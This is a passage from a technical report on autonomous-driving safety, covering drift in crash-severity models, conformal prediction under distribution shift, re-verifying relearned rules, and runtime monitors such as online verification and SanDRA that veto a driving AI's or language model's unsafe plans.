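Marcoux and colleagues used 2,000 records from each of the six years they studied and let the effects vary with the time since 1989. The table gives the estimated change in a driver's probability of an incapacitating or fatal injury.

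| Circumstance of the crash | 1989 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on collision | +359% | +159% |
| Driver under the influence of alcohol | +117% | +139% |
| Interstate highway | +45% | +3% |
| No seat belt | 0% | +114% |

The zero for seat belts is an artefact, because the final model includes "no seat belt" only in combination with the number of years since 1989, which is zero in 1989. The figure for interstates also depends on the chosen formula. Its coefficient is 0.405 − 0.0006t², where t is the number of years since 1989, which gives 0.03 in 2014. The researchers suggest that such formulas can extend the model into future years. By our calculation, this one gives −0.135 for 2019, which would make interstate crashes less severe than others. A rule learned from an extrapolated trend needs new data to confirm it.

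*Unobserved Heterogeneity and Temporal Instability in the Analysis of Work-Zone Crash-Injury Severities* (Islam, Alnawmasi and Mannering, 2020) studied single-vehicle crashes in Florida work zones from 2012 to 2017 and found that the parameters differed significantly from year to year. But the work zones were also in different places each year, so the apparent change in what a given situation leads to may partly be a change in the mix of situations.

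Some effects may be stable enough to use. Bhowmik, Pervaz and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory latent segmentation approach to account for temporally shifting parameters*, analysed American crashes from 2003, 2009 and 2015. Their model sorted the crashes into two groups and estimated separate parameters for each. The parameters shifted mostly in the group with a low risk of injury and stayed stable in the higher-risk group, which is encouraging for rules about severe crashes. Pervaz, Bhowmik and Eluru (2024) likewise found that only some parameters were unstable in their study of a developing country.

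However, effects are not stable in all dangerous crashes. Islam and Mannering (2020), in *A temporal analysis of driver-injury severities*, found many stable effects in crashes without an aggressive driver. In crashes with one, only the effect of wearing a seat belt was stable, and that effect is among those that changed most in the table above. Predictions also depend on the choice of model. For crashes involving distracted drivers, Alnawmasi reports that two kinds of model both showed significant shifts but gave substantially different predictions of injury.

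Apparent shifts can also be noise, because splitting crashes by year leaves fewer in each group. *A note on data segmentation sample size and model specification* argues that worries about these smaller samples are often misplaced, and examines the problem by splitting 80,000 observations at random. Engineers can use random groups as a baseline, since any difference between them is due to chance.

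Most of these studies concern crash severity, so they don't establish that a safe following distance drifts in the same way. The formula for stopping distance stays the same over time, and only the reaction time and braking rate in it can drift. Engineers can measure both. This is a good reason to take a rule's formula from physics where possible and learn only its parameters from data.

### Noticing drift before the crash records arrive

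Crashes are too rare to give an early warning of drift. Suppose 100 cars each drive 1,000 miles a month and crash three times per million miles. They will have 3.6 crashes a year on average. If drift doubles the rate, they will have about seven, but they would have seven or more in 7 percent of years even without drift. Police reports also take time to reach a public dataset. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring signals that are available immediately and using delayed labels to measure true performance.

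One such signal is how often each rule fires. The table shows invented shares for the small tree.

| Answer | Share in the training data | Share last month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 70% | 67% | −3 points |
| Brake gently | 25% | 26% | +1 point |
| Brake hard | 5% | 7% | +2 points |

The total-variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is 3 percentage points, or 0.03. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Engineers can calculate it the same way for speeds, gaps or weather after dividing each into ranges.

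Even without drift, chance alone would produce a distance of about 0.014 on average in this example, given 1,000 independent moments from last month. The distance also depends on how finely engineers divide the data. If parked buses became ten times as common, the shares in the table wouldn't change, because the small tree has no input for them. Grouping situations can hide a true shift but never exaggerate it, so 0.03 is an estimate of the minimum shift.

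Assumptions in a proof are easier to monitor because they are strict limits. If a proof assumes that no vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s², one reliable measurement of 9 m/s² refutes that assumption. The car can log the hardest braking it detects, its own reaction times, the grip of the road and any disagreement between sensors. When a logged value violates a limit, engineers have to rule out a measurement error.

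Monitoring also needs to check that the car is within its permitted operating conditions, because safety claims hold only under those conditions, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains. But the boundaries engineers set for a system don't always match those of the data, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes. A car can therefore be within its permitted conditions and still meet situations the data doesn't cover. For example, an approval might permit rain when the recordings contain only drizzle.

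Unusual behaviour by cars across a fleet is another warning of drift. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which discusses BMW's Personal Pilot L3, gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every fallback manoeuvre by customers' cars.

Alarms involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), three detectors monitored the servers behind a parking service and had to agree before raising an alarm. After a software update changed the servers' behaviour, the detectors took about ten minutes to agree. That delay is harmless for a server, but three detectors could take most of a winter to agree about icy roads.

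The car's own actions can also hide drift. A car that always brakes at gaps under two seconds collects no data on what would happen if it didn't. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that drift can go unnoticed when feedback is this incomplete, and that adapting a model directly to such feedback can add new errors.

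### A statistical guarantee for predictions

A rule about the next few seconds needs a prediction, and predictions are often wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that measures past errors and uses them to bound the next one. Suppose a program predicts the shortest gap to the car ahead over the next four seconds. Engineers run it on K recorded drives that played no part in its training, a step called calibration. For each drive they subtract the true shortest gap from the predicted one, so a positive score means that the prediction was too optimistic. They sort the scores and pick the one in position

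p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 drives and δ = 0.05, this is the 951st smallest score. Call it C. If the next drive comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks. The chance that it is no greater than C is therefore at least 951/1,001, or just over 95 percent.

If C is 0.3 seconds and the program predicts a shortest gap of 2.4 seconds, the true shortest gap will be at least 2.1 seconds with 95 percent probability. The rule "always, the gap exceeds two seconds" then has a worst-case margin of 0.1 seconds. If the program predicts 2.2 seconds, the worst-case margin is −0.1 seconds. In the type of monitor that *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes, a negative worst-case margin triggers a safety override.

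The 95 percent, known as coverage, is an average over all drives. If a tenth of drives are wet, a monitor could cover 97 percent of dry drives but only 80 percent of wet ones and still meet its target. Coverage is also averaged over the sets of calibration drives that engineers might have collected. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter guarantee, which requires the target coverage to hold for all but a small fraction of these sets.

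High coverage can still leave a monitor unsure most of the time. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) tested monitors on recordings from the driverless taxi company Waymo. With 1,066 scenarios for calibration and 567 for testing, coverage stayed above the 90 percent target for every rule. In one comparison, however, the better monitor certified only 32.6 percent of the moments as safe. The researchers drew both sets at random from the same collection, so the test involved no deliberate drift.

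### Allowing for a bounded shift

If the new drives differ from the calibration drives, the basic guarantee no longer holds. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, keep a guarantee by assuming a limit ε on the difference. For total-variation distance, the correction is simple. This distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. If a bound covers a share β of drives under the old conditions, it covers at least

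g(β) = max(0, β − ε)

under the new ones. To keep 95 percent coverage under a shift of at most 0.03, engineers therefore calibrate at 98 percent, since 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95. We calculated the table below from the paper's formulas.

| Largest shift allowed (ε) | Calibration level | Position of C among 1,000 scores | Fewest calibration drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 951st | 19 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 981st | 49 |
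| 0.04 | 99% | 991st | 99 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 1,000th | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | None | No finite bound | No number is enough |

A higher position means a larger C. If C grows from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a predicted gap of 2.4 seconds no longer passes the two-second rule, because subtracting C leaves only 1.9 seconds. At a shift of 0.05 the method fails completely, because 5 percent of drives could be of a new kind, with errors of any size.

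Zhao's group tested the method in simulation in 2023 and again in 2025, in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues). The target was 80 percent coverage in each case below.

| Simulated task | What changed | Estimated shift |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 aircraft staying above a minimum height | Standard deviation of the noise, from 3 to 3.5 feet | 0.142 |
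| Robot arm carrying a box past a human inspector | Range of starting positions, by 1 cm in two directions | 0.051 |
| One drone in a swarm of five, avoiding obstacles | Reference speed, from 6 to 5.9 | 0.172 |
| Swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones | Reference speed, from 6 to 5.9 | 0.140, 0.077 and 0.145 |

In the aircraft example, only the corrected version of the most direct method reached 80 percent. The uncorrected version also fell short for the swarm of five. In the robot task, the researchers excluded attempts where the arm failed to place the box, so the guarantee doesn't cover those failures.

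Small changes produced large total-variation distances. Slowing the drones by less than 2 percent gave a distance of up to 0.172. Every distance in the table is above 0.05, so under this measure none of the shifts would allow a 95 percent guarantee, however much calibration data the researchers collected. The distances can be this large because the measure ignores how far a score moves. If every prediction error grew by a hundredth of a second, the distance could be very large even though the monitor would need only a slightly wider bound.

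Long and colleagues study corrections based on distances that measure how far values move, such as the Wasserstein distance. If every prediction error grew by a hundredth of a second, the Wasserstein distance would be only a hundredth of a second. These corrections also need a known bound on the shift. Their experiments include predicting trajectories for automated driving.

If only the mix of situations has changed, engineers can reweight the calibration drives instead. For example, if 10 percent of the calibration drives were wet but 20 percent of drives are wet now, each wet calibration drive counts twice and each dry one 0.89 times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, apply this idea to temporal-logic rules learned from data. They adjust a learned formula using a small set of recordings from the new conditions, then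 recalibrate it with weights estimated from how close each recording is to its neighbours in the old and new data. The theory assumes that the same drive would still get the same label and that every new situation had some chance of appearing in the old data. Reweighting therefore can't help with a hazard that was absent from the old data.

### Who supplies the bound

Engineers have to supply ε themselves. Zhao's group estimated it by comparing samples from both conditions, which for the robot arm meant 800 runs of each. They did this only to check the method, and describe ε as a tuning parameter in practice. A car company has no sample of next year's traffic, but it could measure the shifts between past winters and summers, or between cities, and choose a value above the largest. The safety argument should present this value as an informed guess about the future. Rahaman and Deshmukh simulate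 the changed surroundings with a generative model and apply the same kind of correction for the model's errors. Engineers then need a bound on how far the simulated surroundings are from the real ones.

If engineers set the bound on the shift too low, the monitor keeps running with no sign that its guarantee has lapsed. Suppose they calibrate at 98 percent for a shift of 0.03, but the true shift is 0.10. Coverage could then fall to 88 percent, and the share of drives that break the prediction bound could rise from 5 to 12 percent. The car can check each prediction four seconds later, long before any crash record arrives. If the true failure rate were at most 5 percent, 12 or more failures in 100 independent drives would occur by chance less than once in 200 such samples. Engineers have to exclude drives in which an override changed what happened, and they can't count drives on the same snowy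 morning as independent.

### Relearning and proving again

Detecting drift is useful only if engineers have decided in advance how to respond. The right response depends on what has changed, and many changes don't require new rules.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A leader brakes harder than the proof assumes | Keep a longer distance | The collision proof, with a higher limit |
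| Rule firings shift by more than the allowed amount | Drive more cautiously in the affected situations | Calibration, and estimates of the overall crash rate |
| A recording agency changes its categories | Stop importing new records | The translation into codes, then the logical checks |
| A leaf's rate of danger changes | Use the more cautious answer | Learning, and all proofs that depend on the new rules |
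| A new hazard appears that no field expresses | Exclude the places where it occurs, if the car can recognise them | The list of fields, learning and all proofs |

When engineers relearn the rules, they shouldn't discard all the old data. Recent data represents current traffic better, but older data may contain most of the examples of a rare hazard. Engineers can give recent drives more weight and keep the old rare cases, after checking that those emergencies would still unfold the same way.

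Before the new rules are tested, a solver can search for an input on which the old and new rules give different answers. Suppose a relearned version of the small tree brakes at gaps under 1.8 seconds on dry roads and under 2.4 on wet ones, instead of under two seconds on both. On dry roads with gaps from 1.8 to just under 2 seconds, the new tree keeps its speed where the old one braked gently. On wet roads with gaps from 2 to just under 2.4 seconds, it brakes hard where the old one kept its speed. The change on dry roads needs justification because the car has become less cautious there.

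For two single trees, a program can list every region by comparing each old leaf with each new one. This is harder for ensembles. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani counted the distinct regions in ensembles trained to detect vehicle collisions, and the number grew exponentially as they added trees. Engineers can instead look for the largest difference between the two versions' scores. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents VERITAS, a program that searches for an ensemble's highest output. It can stop at any time with a lower and an upper bound on that output, and it produces concrete inputs. To compare two versions that add up their trees' scores, engineers can combine all the trees into one ensemble and reverse the signs of the old scores. The combined ensemble's highest output is the most that the new version can raise the score of any input.

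Knowing where the answers differ also reduces the work of re-proving properties. If the old tree satisfied a property about single inputs, any counterexample in the new tree must lie where their answers differ. Both regions in the example have gaps of at least 1.8 seconds, so we know without a new search that the new tree still never answers "keep speed" at a gap under one second. If the two versions agree everywhere, all the old proofs about answers still hold. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes similar tools for software, which check whether two versions of a program are equivalent. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the steps of an old proof to verify an updated network faster.

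Proofs of collision avoidance need more care because one changed answer affects everything afterwards, so engineers generally have to recompute the reachable sets. The learned cruise controller is an exception because its proof relied only on the hand-written braking state.

The new rules are then released in stages. They can first run in the cars without controlling them, so that engineers can see where their outputs differ from those of the old rules in real traffic. This can't show how other drivers would react, so the new rules then have to control a few cars, followed by the cars in one region and finally the whole fleet. The number of encounters with situations where the outputs differ matters more than the number of weeks. If only one drive in 100 includes such an encounter, it takes about 300,000 drives to collect the 3,000 failure-free encounters that the rule of three requires for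 a failure rate limit of 1 in 1,000.

Before releasing the rules, the company should also decide when it would withdraw them, as regulators may require. Restoring the previous version can remedy a faulty update, but if drift has already invalidated that version, it will be unsafe too. The company therefore needs a way to restrict the cars to conditions in which the old assumptions still hold, such as lower speeds or dry roads, or to take them off the road.

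## Using verified rules to supervise a driving AI

Engineers can use a rule set only to label recordings for training, or they can let it take control of the car from the driving AI. The more authority the rules have over the AI, the more engineers need to prove about them. The table lists six roles, from least to most authority.

| Role | What the rules do | Verification result needed |
|---|---|---|
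| Labelling training data | Attach labels such as "too close" to recorded scenes | No gaps or contradictions, and the same label for entries that mean the same thing |
| Shaping training | Add rewards or penalties while the driving AI learns | Scores that move in the expected direction, and no full reward for useless behaviour such as never moving |
| Logging violations | Record broken rules without intervening | A formula that matches the wording of the law, and answers that stay the same within the sensors' error |
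| Ranking plans | Score several proposed plans | Proof that a plan with a collision never outranks one without |
| Vetoing a plan | Reject a plan before the car follows it | Proof that every plan that passes leaves the car able to avoid a collision |
| Triggering a fallback | Take control away from the driving AI | Proof that the fallback is safe from every state in which the rules can trigger it |

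In the first two roles, the rules affect the driving AI only while it learns. Even perfect rules give no guarantee, because nothing forces the trained system to follow them. For example, the cruise controllers that Kresse and colleagues retrained with safety rewards all still crashed in simulation. A scoring system that ranks plans, such as FLoRA, always selects one, even if every plan on the list ends in a crash. A veto can reject the whole list, so the car needs a fallback.

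The crash-severity rules from New York are suitable only for low-authority roles, such as shortlisting scenes for a person to review. By our earlier estimate, they flag about 73 of every 1,000 recorded crashes, and 62 of those 73 caused injury. But about 238 of the 927 unflagged crashes (26 percent) also caused injury, compared with 30 percent of all crashes. The absence of a flag is therefore almost no evidence of safety and can't be used to certify a plan.

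### Logging violations of traffic law

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a monitor for the logging role in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*. It splits each legal rule into a trigger and a judgment. For the Chinese rule on following distance, the trigger is that the car is on the main lanes of a highway, below 100 km/h, with a vehicle ahead, and the judgment is that the distance to that vehicle exceeds 50 metres. The monitor evaluates a judgment only when its trigger holds, which saves computing time and prevents it from applying a rule in situations the rule doesn't cover.

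The regulation has 25 articles on how motor vehicles drive, which the researchers divided into 93 smaller rules. They implemented six representative articles. Some contain exact numbers, but others use vague words. For example, a driver who changes lanes may not "impede" other vehicles. The researchers learned thresholds for these words from recordings of Chinese traffic, so this is one of the few recent systems in which a vehicle runs rules learned from data.

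They counted a lane change as impeding the car behind if that car braked noticeably or moved away from its usual position in the lane. They then fitted a line to separate these lane changes from the others. The minimum distance to the car behind, in metres, is

d = 13.6 − 3.4 × Δv

where Δv is the speed of the car changing lanes minus the speed of the car behind, in metres per second. The result can't go below 0 or above 50. At equal speeds the minimum is 13.6 metres, and if the car behind is 5 metres per second faster, it is 30.6 metres.

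The line separates the two groups poorly. It missed 8 of the 33 lane changes that clearly disturbed the car behind, and it wrongly flagged 160 that did not. By our calculation, about six in seven of its flags were false, even on the data used to fit it. Yu and colleagues want few false accusations because they designed the monitor for government use, but they accepted a false-positive rate of 24 percent for this rule. By contrast, their threshold for left turns across oncoming traffic produced more misses (42) than false alarms (9).

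When the monitor was run on every recorded vehicle, 95 percent of the vehicles it checked for speed broke the speed rule and 84 percent broke the following-distance rule. Most of these drivers were in congested traffic and could hardly have complied with a minimum speed of 100 km/h or a distance of 50 metres. A log of these violations provides useful information about the law, but using the same rules to veto a driving AI's plans would reject almost any plan in a traffic jam.

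The team also installed the monitor in an FAW Jiefang commercial vehicle and staged three violations at a test site. The monitor detected all three, and each check took about 1.3 milliseconds. One violation was driving on a lane line, which the rule permits for up to six seconds because 99 percent of recorded lane changes took no longer than that, so the monitor reported the violation six seconds after the vehicle moved onto the line. That delay is acceptable for logging violations but may be far too long for a system meant to prevent a crash.

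### One control cycle

For a veto, the car has to check each plan before following it, which researchers call online verification. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated it in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a later version that works as follows:

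1. The driving AI proposes a plan for the next few seconds. It usually assumes that other road users will do whatever is most likely.
2. The monitor computes every place that other road users could legally occupy at each moment of the plan.
3. It finds the last moment in the plan from which the car can still escape every possible collision. It then computes a fallback that starts at that moment, either braking or swerving into a free lane.
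4. If this succeeds, the car gets a new approved plan, which consists of the first part of the AI's proposal followed by the fallback.
5. If it fails, the car continues with the approved plan from the previous cycle, which already ends in a fallback.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a stationary vehicle is 100 metres ahead, and the AI proposes to keep this speed for five seconds. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The car would cover 6 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, so it needs 46 metres to stop. The approved plan is therefore to keep speed for the first 54 metres, or 2.7 seconds, and then brake.

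In the next cycle, the AI proposes a new plan. If it has detected the vehicle and the plan slows the car in time, the monitor approves the plan and the car never uses the stored fallback. If the AI keeps proposing the same speed, the car brakes when the 2.7 seconds run out and stops just short of the vehicle.

We can prove by induction that the car always has a safe plan to follow. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. If it has an approved plan in one cycle, in the next cycle it either gets a new approved plan or keeps the old one. The fallback also has to end in a state the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place or following another car at a safe distance.

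A car can often still swerve when it is too late to brake. In Pek and Althoff's formula, the time needed to move sideways by w metres is √(2w/a) plus the steering delay, where a is the sideways acceleration. With the study's values of 3.5 metres for w, 8 m/s² for a and 0.3 seconds for the delay, swerving takes 1.24 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car travels about 25 metres in that time, compared with the 46 metres it needs to brake in our example. Below about 9 metres per second, braking would take less distance than swerving. But tyres can't provide 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration on ice, so the monitor needs a good estimate of the grip.

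This proof does not depend on how the AI chose its plan, so engineers can retrain or replace the driving AI without repeating the proof, as they could with the learned cruise controller and its braking state. This matters because the AI is much harder to analyse than the monitor. According to *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems*, Tesla's Autopilot has used 48 neural networks that together make 1,000 predictions at each time step. A monitor can be far simpler because it has only one task.

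Safety then depends on whether the checker computes the right answer in time, whether the car can carry out the fallback, and whether perception gives the monitor a correct picture of the road, including the limits of what the sensors can see. A bad planner can still make the car slow, jerky or useless.

### Tests with bad planners and real traffic

Researchers have tested this claim by having the monitor supervise planners unfit for real use. Pek and Althoff wrote a malicious planner that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. They installed it in a BMW 7 Series and placed a foam dummy vehicle in the lane. The planner accelerated to about 10 metres per second without reacting to the dummy, but the fallback took over and stopped the car directly in front of it. In other tests, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked, and into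 the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to critical scenes recorded in urban traffic. The car executed only safe plans, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. The study defines safety legally, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules. A press release from the journal's publisher, *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, gives the same condition. If an oncoming driver illegally crosses into the car's lane, the proof doesn't apply. The 2021 version can widen its predictions, but only after it detects that a particular road user has begun to misbehave.

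Pek and Althoff recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, then ran the monitor on the recordings to find out how often it would intervene in ordinary driving. They report the trip with the most interventions, in which 101 of the monitor's 6,157 checks failed. They examined each failure by hand.

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
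| The car's picture of its surroundings was very uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The monitor did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver failed to find a fallback that existed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove into a car park outside the map | 7 | No |

More than half of the failures were therefore unjustified. Most of these occurred because the monitor had no right-of-way rules. For instance, it treated a left turn by an oncoming vehicle across the car's path as possible even when the law required that vehicle to wait. Adding them would remove these false alarms, but the proof would then also depend on other drivers giving way.

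BMW supported the test drives and helped to fund the 2020 study. The Technical University of Munich's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes a project with Ford to verify plans during driving. Both are research projects, not deployments in cars on sale. Pek and Althoff write that authorities need to regulate the safety of autonomous vehicles before manufacturers could have the technique certified.

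### How often a monitor may be wrong

A false veto rejects a safe plan. Suppose a monitor makes 10 checks per second, one check in a million gives a false veto, and every veto makes the car brake at once. A million checks take 100,000 seconds, so the car brakes needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. Someone who drives an hour a day may tolerate that, but a fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 10 hours a day would brake needlessly about 360 times a day.

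In the Munich recording, 54 of 6,157 checks were false vetoes, or about one in 114. At 10 checks per second, a car that braked at every false veto would brake every 11 seconds on average, although in practice the failures come in clusters. For example, all seven map failures came from a single situation.

The stored plan makes false vetoes much less disruptive. In the example of the stationary vehicle, if a check fails by mistake after one second, the car still has an approved plan to keep its speed for another 1.7 seconds. If the next check succeeds, passengers notice nothing. At 10 checks per second, about 17 checks in a row would have to fail before the car braked. If the mistakes were independent, this would practically never happen. But a missing right-of-way rule can cause one failure after another until the other vehicle has passed. The longest unjustified fallback in the recording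 lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 percent.

Engineers could also make the system ignore a veto unless several checks in a row agree. This would remove isolated mistakes but also delay justified vetoes. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 6 metres while waiting for two more checks, and the proof has to include those metres in the stopping distance.

Passengers might accept some extra braking if the car also keeps a sensible distance. Pek (2020) reports user studies of a cruise control system in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, a thesis on the same technique. The studies suggest that the safety layer made people feel safer and more comfortable.

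### Checking a language model's decisions

In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) replace the planner with a language model. Their system, SanDRA, gives the model a short text description of the road, the car's speed and the vehicles nearby. The model outputs three ranked options, each combining a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).

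SanDRA translates each option into temporal logic. "Accelerate", for example, becomes "always, the acceleration exceeds 0.2 m/s²". It then computes the set of all states the car could reach while obeying this formula and avoiding the places other vehicles may occupy. If this set becomes empty at any step, the option is impossible and SanDRA tries the next one. If all three fail or the model doesn't answer in time, the car uses a fallback.

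In one example, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second and the user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, but a vehicle was in the way and the set of reachable states became empty after 2.4 seconds. The second choice, moving right at the same speed, also led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed.

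SanDRA checks whether there is at least one safe way to carry out the option. Like the earlier collision proofs, it computes a reachable set that may be too large. In those proofs, an overly large set could only cause false alarms, but here it can make SanDRA accept an option that a real car couldn't carry out. An empty set still proves that the option is impossible. If the set isn't empty, the guarantee depends on finding an actual path within it or having a fallback ready.

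The researchers compared versions of SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check, in simulated highway traffic. They ran each system 30 times in each of three settings. The distances in the table are for the least crowded setting.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time spent in fallback | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53 to 93% | None | 116.5 m |
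| SanDRA, others do what is most likely | 73 to 83% | About 7% | 114.4 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97 to 100% | 25 to 26% | 84.4 m |
| SanDRA, others may do anything the model allows | 100% | 4 to 8% | 113.6 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 26 to 27% | 85.6 m |

How SanDRA predicted the movements of other vehicles made the biggest difference to safety. When it considered only their most likely movements, it crashed in at least one run in six, and in the least crowded setting it crashed more often than DiLu. In that setting, considering all their possible movements eliminated collisions and barely reduced the distance driven. Adding traffic rules then cut the distance by a quarter, largely because most runs began with the car closer to the vehicle ahead than the rules allow. Even with the rules added, SanDRA complied with all of them only about two thirds of the time.

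Each run lasted six seconds, so the 90 runs behind each row amount to nine minutes of driving. By the rule of three, 90 runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below about 3 percent per run. The evidence is weaker than that because the researchers repeated the same 10 starting situations three times. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so they used a stronger version of its "slower" command as the fallback, which means the results don't test the fallback in the proof.

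Speed is another obstacle. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, but GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, during which a car at 30 metres per second would travel 167 metres. The simulated car made five decisions per second, so the simulation must have waited for the model. A smaller model, Qwen3, needed 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of actions without a language model was faster than waiting for one to answer, so the model is useful only if it chooses better among the safe options than a simpler program would.

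### Failures that the monitor shares or causes

The most serious failure is a perception error, because the planner and the monitor often use the same picture of the road. If the camera software misses the stationary vehicle in the earlier example, the planner proposes to keep the car's speed and the monitor allows it. Pek and Althoff's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its field of view.

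A separate sensor for the monitor reduces this risk. If a camera and a radar each miss one stationary vehicle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss the same vehicle once in a million. Heavy rain can impair both, however, so engineers have to measure how often the two fail together. The monitor can also assume that road users are present where no sensor could detect them. Koschi (2020), in a doctoral thesis on predicting traffic, represents these hidden road users as phantom objects. A phantom child behind a parked bus would make the monitor reject a plan to drive past quickly, provided that the car recognises that the bus blocks its view.

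An alarm can also come too late. In the example, the monitor allows for a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act. If the true delay is 0.5 seconds, the car travels 4 metres further and hits the stationary vehicle at about 6.3 metres per second (14 mph). The time the check takes also varies with the traffic. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, address this by computing a rough, cautious answer first and refining it if time remains. On a crowded street, the monitor may therefore reject a plan it would have approved with more time. A monitor that relies on a learned prediction also needs calibration and has to allow for drift.

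Sometimes the fallback is dangerous. Suppose a false veto makes the car brake at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s while another car is following two thirds of a second behind. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a closing speed of 7.5 m/s. The braking still counts as safe under the proof, because Pek and Althoff's planner ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane. It leaves them out because the law requires them to keep a safe distance.

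Engineers can reduce the danger by preferring gentle fallbacks when there is enough room and by including following vehicles in the model where possible. They also need to check where the car ends up. Stopping is safe in a parking bay but may not be on a motorway just over the crest of a hill. A fallback that swerves onto the shoulder depends on the whole shoulder being clear, including the part the sensors can't yet see.

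### Rules that no plan can satisfy

In SanDRA's junction example, the third option passed the collision check but failed once the researchers added traffic rules. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule forbids abrupt braking without a reason. SanDRA therefore triggered the fallback, which counts as a valid reason for braking.

Both rules are sensible and free of logical errors, but no plan satisfied both in that situation. Engineers can use a solver to look for such situations in advance. This is harder than checking a rule set's answers, because the solver has to find a state in which every available action breaks some rule. Writing an exception for each case quickly becomes impractical, so engineers often rank the rules instead.

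Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use the example of a broken-down vehicle that blocks a lane. A car behind it must either stop making progress or leave its lane to pass. Their planner chooses the plan with the least serious violation. It compares plans on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then second.

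In this invented example, each plan gets a violation level from 0 (none) to 9 for each rule, with the most important rule on the left.

| Plan | Collision | Doesn't return to its lane | Loses progress | Leaves its lane | Combined number | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the vehicle | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0090 | 18 |
| Pass with plenty of room and return | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0057 | 17 |
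| Pass and stay in the other lane | 0 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 0939 | 51 |
| Squeeze past and scrape the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1012 | 12 |

The best plan has the lowest combined number, so the car passes with plenty of room and returns. The last column shows what can happen if engineers add up the violations instead, here with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Scraping the vehicle then ranks first, because good progress outweighs a minor collision. A larger weight for collisions would fix this case, but engineers would have to find weights that work in every other situation too.

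Halder and colleagues combine the levels in a similar way but use binary digits instead of decimal ones. An ordinary solver can then minimise a single number, whereas the usual method solves a separate problem for each rule. They also measure violations by both size and duration. The ordinary margin for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so half a second in the wrong lane scores the same as ten seconds at the same distance over the line.

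Rounding violations to levels can hide a minor collision. If level 0 for collisions included overlaps of up to 10 centimetres, a plan that lightly scraped the vehicle would tie with one that missed it. For the most important rule, level 0 must therefore include only plans with no violation.

A planner of this kind also returns the least bad plan even when every plan breaks the top rule, so it can't replace a veto. Engineers can use online verification to reject every plan without a safe escape, then rank the remaining plans by the other rules. If no plan remains, the car follows its stored fallback.

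## Stating the guarantee for deployment and approval

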